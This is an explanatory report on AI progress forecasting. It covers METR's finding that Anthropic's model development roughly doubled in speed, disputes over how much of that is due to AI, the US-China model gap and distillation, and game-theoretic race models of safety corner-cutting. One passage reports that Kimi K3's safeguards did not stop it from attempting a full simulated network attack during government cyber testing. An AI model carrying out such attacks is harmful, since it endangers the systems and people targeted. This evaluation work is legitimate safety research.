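Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic develops its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for such work. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI.

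METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

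METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This share matters more for forecasting than the doubling itself, because only the part due to AI can compound, but it is also the figure outsiders are least able to check. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the evidence Anthropic withheld included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

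Even a milestone that may already have passed was hard to date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group. They estimated that AI's acceleration of research was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in February they had judged AI's help with software research to be behind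 the scenario's schedule.

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows down.

The group reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave the third quarter of 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much faster they worked gave mid-2028. The group also returned to its main model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, but it moved later when the group also required them to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

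This last method is somewhat suspect because the simulations it keeps have unusually aggressive settings. If the model missed the speed-up because it left something out, these simulations may have matched November by luck and could still be wrong about 2027. The authors looked for the cause of the miss but could not settle on one. The other methods are less independent than they look, because most rely on data from a single company.

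### Doubts about the speed-up

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration, though he had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive with AI would also want to give them more chips, so AI's help and experiment compute probably grew together. They have different consequences for forecasting, because a company has to pay for more chips and wait for someone to make them.

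Another dispute concerns how much faster AI makes the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that they must become far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. They also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same chips takes the square of that, or four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold in informal polls.

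Tadepalli doubts that they meant it. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute to use current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That probably understates the total speed-up from AI, because GPT-5.2 was already of some use, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. But staff have reported larger gains than outsiders estimated before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 1.55 times, compared with the 4 times suggested by the staff survey.

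Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, its public models had trailed far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November its Gemini models had caught up. That is hard to explain if the laboratory with the best internal models pulls ahead of the rest. DeepMind's results on automating research also look more like OpenAI's than like those METR describes at Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare.

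Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. An AI might do all of a company's AI research and still lack the data it needs to master medicine, law or engineering. METR studied only AI research, so its findings cannot show how long that step would take.

Other readers thought the forecasters should have seen the acceleration coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, while Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

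The public evidence that Anthropic's acceleration is real is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of it. The group's new dates depend on the acceleration coming mostly from AI and continuing to compound, and the evidence for that is mostly private.

### How other forecasters did

Todd's review, published two weeks before METR's report, compared 18 months of AI progress with what several kinds of forecasters had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

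The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and thought himself more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94% by September.

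Todd attributes much of his error to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. This was a reasonable judgement in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress would last, but it did. Forecasts often go wrong this way, because a new trend is hard to tell from noise until it has gone on for some time.

A short run of fast progress also makes optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario. They had expected the best model to score 85% on a standard test of fixing software faults by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction, while its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.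 They later raised the overall figure to 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. Critics who called the group too hasty in 2025 had a point, but within a year the scenario was among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's review.

Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as forecasters' knowledge of AI does. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

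### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that the lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for everyone to spread their expectations over many years. A forecaster who is confident of a narrow range would have to assume that almost none of the experts who disagree understand the question better.

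Ord uses Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, as an example. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a sensible politician would sum this up as having no idea when it will happen. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away.

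A planner cannot simply choose the most convenient date in such a range. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doesn't expect waiting to help, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive. METR's findings support him. They place the start of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2025, 13 months before the independent assessment appeared.

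Ord wrote before that assessment, which gives more weight to early dates. But even the AI Futures Project's new forecast gives a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI won't exist by the start of 2028. A six-month pause starting on a chosen date would do little if the dangerous systems were still ten years off, and an agreement that takes ten years to negotiate would be useless if they arrived in 2027.

Ord recommends that governments and universities prepare more for early dates than the probabilities alone would justify, because they would be least ready for an early arrival. He is less sure that AI safety specialists should do the same. Many of them already work as if advanced AI were imminent, and he worries that they are neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding research fields and training people. He also worries that if a famous date passes without advanced AI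 arriving, the public may stop listening to the people who warned about it, even if they had always said it was only one possibility.

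## Forecasting who: DeepSeek, Moonshot and the gap between American and Chinese developers

Even a perfect forecast of when advanced AI will arrive would leave open who will build it. Most attempts to predict this compare the United States with China, because their companies make nearly all of the strongest models. In under four years, the lead the US government believed it had over China shrank from years to months and then, by some accounts, to weeks, largely because of two Chinese models.

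### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts estimated that the United States was at least three years ahead of China (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The American government had just begun to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone could download it. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind in September 2024, only four months earlier. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, higher than OpenAI's o1-mini from that September (136.6) but lower than its o1 from December (142.7).

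R1 had also taken surprisingly little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4×10^24 operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years before. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI announced a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower.

Investors had been betting that AI would need ever more chips. On 27 January Nvidia, the main supplier, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The government responded more slowly. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models. In its first evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, according to its parent agency, NIST.

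The alarm about R1 was partly justified. The three-year estimate was clearly wrong by then, but DeepSeek did not keep narrowing the gap. In December 2025 its V3.2 scored 144.6, the same as a Google model from the end of March, which put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026

By mid-2026 American officials and executives were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI (2026) had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

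Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever. In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that such early results may overstate how reliably a model does real work. On the 35 tests Moonshot itself reported, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had released Sol only a week before K3.

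Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. In the same month he told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

British and American government testers found a much larger gap, at least in hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17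 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

Moonshot soon told investors that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites in *On Kimi K3*. Investors already valued its rival Z.ai at $65 billion, about ten times its January valuation, although CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. But Moonshot lacked the chips to serve its customers. It stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

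Officials in Washington debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models and how tightly to control access to American ones. The White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking export controls by using Nvidia chips. Neither company had publicly addressed the charge by the end of July, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro in October.

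### Why estimates of the lead disagree

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the US-China AI gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in March. But on 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

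These figures conflict less than they seem to. On Epoch AI's index, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was 3% below Fable 5's 160. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4's score of 800 was 37% below the 1,260 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither percentage means much, because both scales have an arbitrary zero. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, nine months of progress is 10.5 points, or less than 7% of Fable 5's score. Also, the 3% describes models already released, while the nine months is an outer estimate of where Chinese models may end up.

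Percentages can also hide large differences when a test is too easy. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show this.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
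| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to full marks on the first two tests, so those tests can't distinguish them. PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles used here are not public, so developers could not have tuned their models to them. The choice of tests matters a lot, since V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

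CAISI and Epoch AI combine tests of different difficulty using item response theory, a method from school examinations. In CAISI's version, each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI rescales the capabilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

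Converting a difference in scores into months also requires choosing between two measures, which the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score, and this is the lead that matters for a pause. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

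On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 put K3 between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. Moonshot and Z.ai were on course to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. This projected gap was larger because Mythos Preview scored far above the previous best models, and because Chinese scores were rising more slowly than Anthropic's.

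The same analysis gives a very different result with a different index. On the Artificial Analysis index, in which short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the score, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on that index, but never on Epoch AI's. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's as a better measure of general ability. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

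The longer record suggests that the American lead varies but doesn't disappear. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. People who expected that trend to continue had reason to be surprised only by K3's size.

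### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The public got no comparable model until Fable 5 in June, three and a half months after the staff got access to Mythos Preview.

A forum exchange from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how much the estimated gap depends on whether unreleased models are counted. One commenter compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and concluded that China was less than two months behind. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at around six months.

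scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding back their best models, since they were unsure which releases the law would allow. If so, caution about releases makes rivals appear closer, and the apparent closeness then becomes an argument against caution. The error could also run the other way, if a Chinese developer has a strong unreleased model.

### Changes of leader among American companies

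The leading country has been easier to predict than the leading company. In Epoch AI's record, every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American, but American developers kept overtaking one another.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
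| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Above 155.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 161, by scaling01's conversion |

The lead changed at least five times in 13 months, and Google DeepMind's first lead lasted 16 days. Some of these leads are smaller than the index's margin of error, but anyone who had picked a winner from the latest scores would have had to keep changing the pick. Google, whose recovery by November impressed Tadepalli, had been behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026.

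The leading Chinese developer changes too. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 the most capable it had tested in April 2026. By June Z.ai had the strongest open-weight model, and in July Moonshot led again. CAISI had already noted the growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier. Xiaomi, better known for smartphones, had two of the ten most-used models on the platform OpenRouter in October.

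### How followers catch up

In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had bought subscriptions to American models in bulk since 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. They also claimed that the practice had let DeepSeek understate its costs, which it had put at $5.6 million for one training run. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

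There is much better evidence that distillation happens than there is about how much it helps. Anthropic says it has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese developers. scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress became suspiciously fast and found that Chinese progress had outpaced American progress since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 considered this weak evidence, because followers usually move faster than leaders, who have to find out what works.

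Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Epoch AI reports that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to the others, takes a great deal of computation for long texts. The analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese researchers had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. American developers have since adopted several Chinese techniques, according to *America First*.

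Smuggled chips make the remaining difference hard to measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total compute as China, but that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the Americans. A forecaster would therefore need to predict both the supply of chips and whether the Chinese government will concentrate them.

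People take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI within a few years. Methods brought from abroad matter less in DeepSeek's case than one might expect, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in China and reportedly made a point of hiring people trained there. New entrants can also start from a rival's published work. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the Chinese industry explain that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the rest of the gap with further training.

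Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, and Parrack warns that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. But the thief would still need to build the model's successor. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals both weights and research secrets but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. *Why America Wins*, also from the AI Futures Project, defends this forecast. Its argument is plausible if the lead depends on steady research, but less so if the stolen model can already do most of that research.

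### The gap if the leaders slowed

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026) argue that today's gap between American and Chinese models is the wrong figure for judging a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from Chinese compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff, training environments bought from American suppliers and the use of American models in research. They would rather ask, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?", because a slowdown could shrink the second part.

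The table shows how long China would take to catch up, assuming it is six months behind, keeps pace with the frontier, and gets half its progress from the United States. The figure of one-half is only an illustration.

| | American developers go at half speed | American developers stop |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its present speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| China loses the half that derives from the United States | Never, while both speeds last | 12 months |

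The table quantifies Larks's point that an American slowdown might slow China too. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also thinks that people who expect pacing to let China win misread its capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief, around 1960, that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

November's reports give the argument some support. The Russian outlet BFM.ru (2026), summarising a Reuters report, attributes a slowdown in Chinese AI to new American chip restrictions and to stricter measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. If Chinese progress slows when American inputs become scarcer, it must have depended on them to some extent. But both changes came at about the same time, so nobody can yet tell how much each contributed to the slowdown.

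The argument would fail if most Chinese capability turned out to be homegrown. CEPA, a Washington think tank, takes the success of two Chinese frontier developers as a sign that China will eventually reach advanced AI, whatever mix of distillation and engineering went into R1 and K3. Anthropic, by contrast, says Chinese developers have come close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic sells the models in question and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation, though it also gives talent some of the credit.

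A slowdown also does not cut off American inputs by itself. A follower six months behind can keep distilling the models already on sale until it has nearly caught up and has nothing new to copy. Parrack's version of pacing slows research while companies go on deploying AI, so it would still allow this copying. The outcome in the bottom row of the table would require American companies to stop the copying as well as slow down, and the government to stop the smuggling. Even then, China might replace what it had lost with its own chips and training data, much as the Soviet Union found uranium once Stalin was willing to pay for it.

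Every leading American developer would have to take part, too. If one kept releasing stronger models, Chinese companies could distil them, and the past two years suggest that the developer that kept going would soon be in the lead.

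## Race models: what competitors do when they are unsure who is ahead

Developers have to decide how much risk to take without knowing exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have tried to work out what competitors in this position would do, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out too much to predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do, but they show which assumptions support or undermine the claim that not knowing who is ahead makes a race safer.

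### Nash equilibrium and two dilemmas

The solution to most of these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both go to the same shop, neither gains by switching to the other alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be bad for everybody.

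People who think a pause cannot work usually see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, while others see it as a trust dilemma. The table ranks the outcomes for one state in each game, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

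In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, even though both would prefer that both stop. In the trust dilemma, a state does best by stopping if its rival stops too. Both stopping is an equilibrium, but so is both racing, and a state will race if it doubts that its rival will stop, because the worst outcome is to stop while the rival races.

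*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, sums up the usual case for racing as the belief that "they" will build advanced AI if "we" don't. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this case is self-defeating. A state would race to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also make the race more likely to cause a war between great powers, a loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that everyone stops, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

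This disagreement is about how states rank the outcomes, and game theory cannot settle it. Two studies from the research organisation RAND show how much depends on the ranking. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model that covers both dilemmas and accounts for states' beliefs about the costs and the timeline. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

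Some company heads have described preferences that fit a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered a question about whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were sure to join it. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, and Amodei has since argued against a pause.

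### The 2013 model, in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of how an AI race could push developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ.

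Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

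Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, so it expects about s − Δ.

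The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake with a safety level of 0.3 and get an expected payoff of 0.3, compared with 0.1 from letting the leader win. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 cuts it to zero. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

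If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has to choose one safety level to use in every situation. Suppose n teams all plan the same level, s, and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at the equilibrium, s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

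In the remaining case, called private information, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then risk skipping precautions that strong teams can still take. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
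| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because they cannot tell when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A small cut changes the winner only if the teams are almost tied, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. But if two teams know from public information that they are closely matched, they also know that a small cut would decide the race, so each cuts a little more than the other until almost no safety is left.

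Private information is less dangerous than public information when capabilities vary widely. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. With two teams, doubling μ cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter, but it only halves the chance that they are close in capability, which is when teams gamble under public information.

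Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing", a strong claim to draw from this table, since it rests mostly on the column in which teams don't know their own capability. They say AI researchers in 2013 were close to that position because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that tracks its unreleased models on an internal index, as Anthropic does, knows much more about itself. For such companies the choice is between private and public information, and each is sometimes safer in the table. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

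More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. In the 2013 model, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that risk also rises when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. But with private information and a μ of 10, going from two teams to five in the 2013 model lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

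No team in this model can choose to stop. One of them always builds the AI, and they decide only how carefully to do it. So even if ignorance reduces corner-cutting, as the model predicts, it doesn't follow that ignorance makes a pause easier.

### What changes when luck matters

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a variable called decisiveness, m. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one, and the paper derives the same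 formula for the leader's safety level.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart relax, because the follower sees little hope of catching up and the leader has less to fear. Rivals who discover that they are close cut corners on safety. In the example that the researchers plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer below that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, says that the 2013 warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

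Luck reduces what a state gains by cutting corners, and a lower m means more luck. If two states have equal scores and one gives up 0.1 of its safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when m is 20, but only to 62% when m is 5 and 52% when m is 1. States that know they are level therefore have much less reason to cut corners when m is low. If each state instead knows only its own score, safety improves more slowly as m falls, because weak states still cut corners in case their rival is strong.

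The crossing point of 6 should not be taken too seriously, though. With the same enmity and μ but extremely high decisiveness, the 2013 formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49.5% for both private and public information, so the difference between secrecy and openness almost disappears again. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

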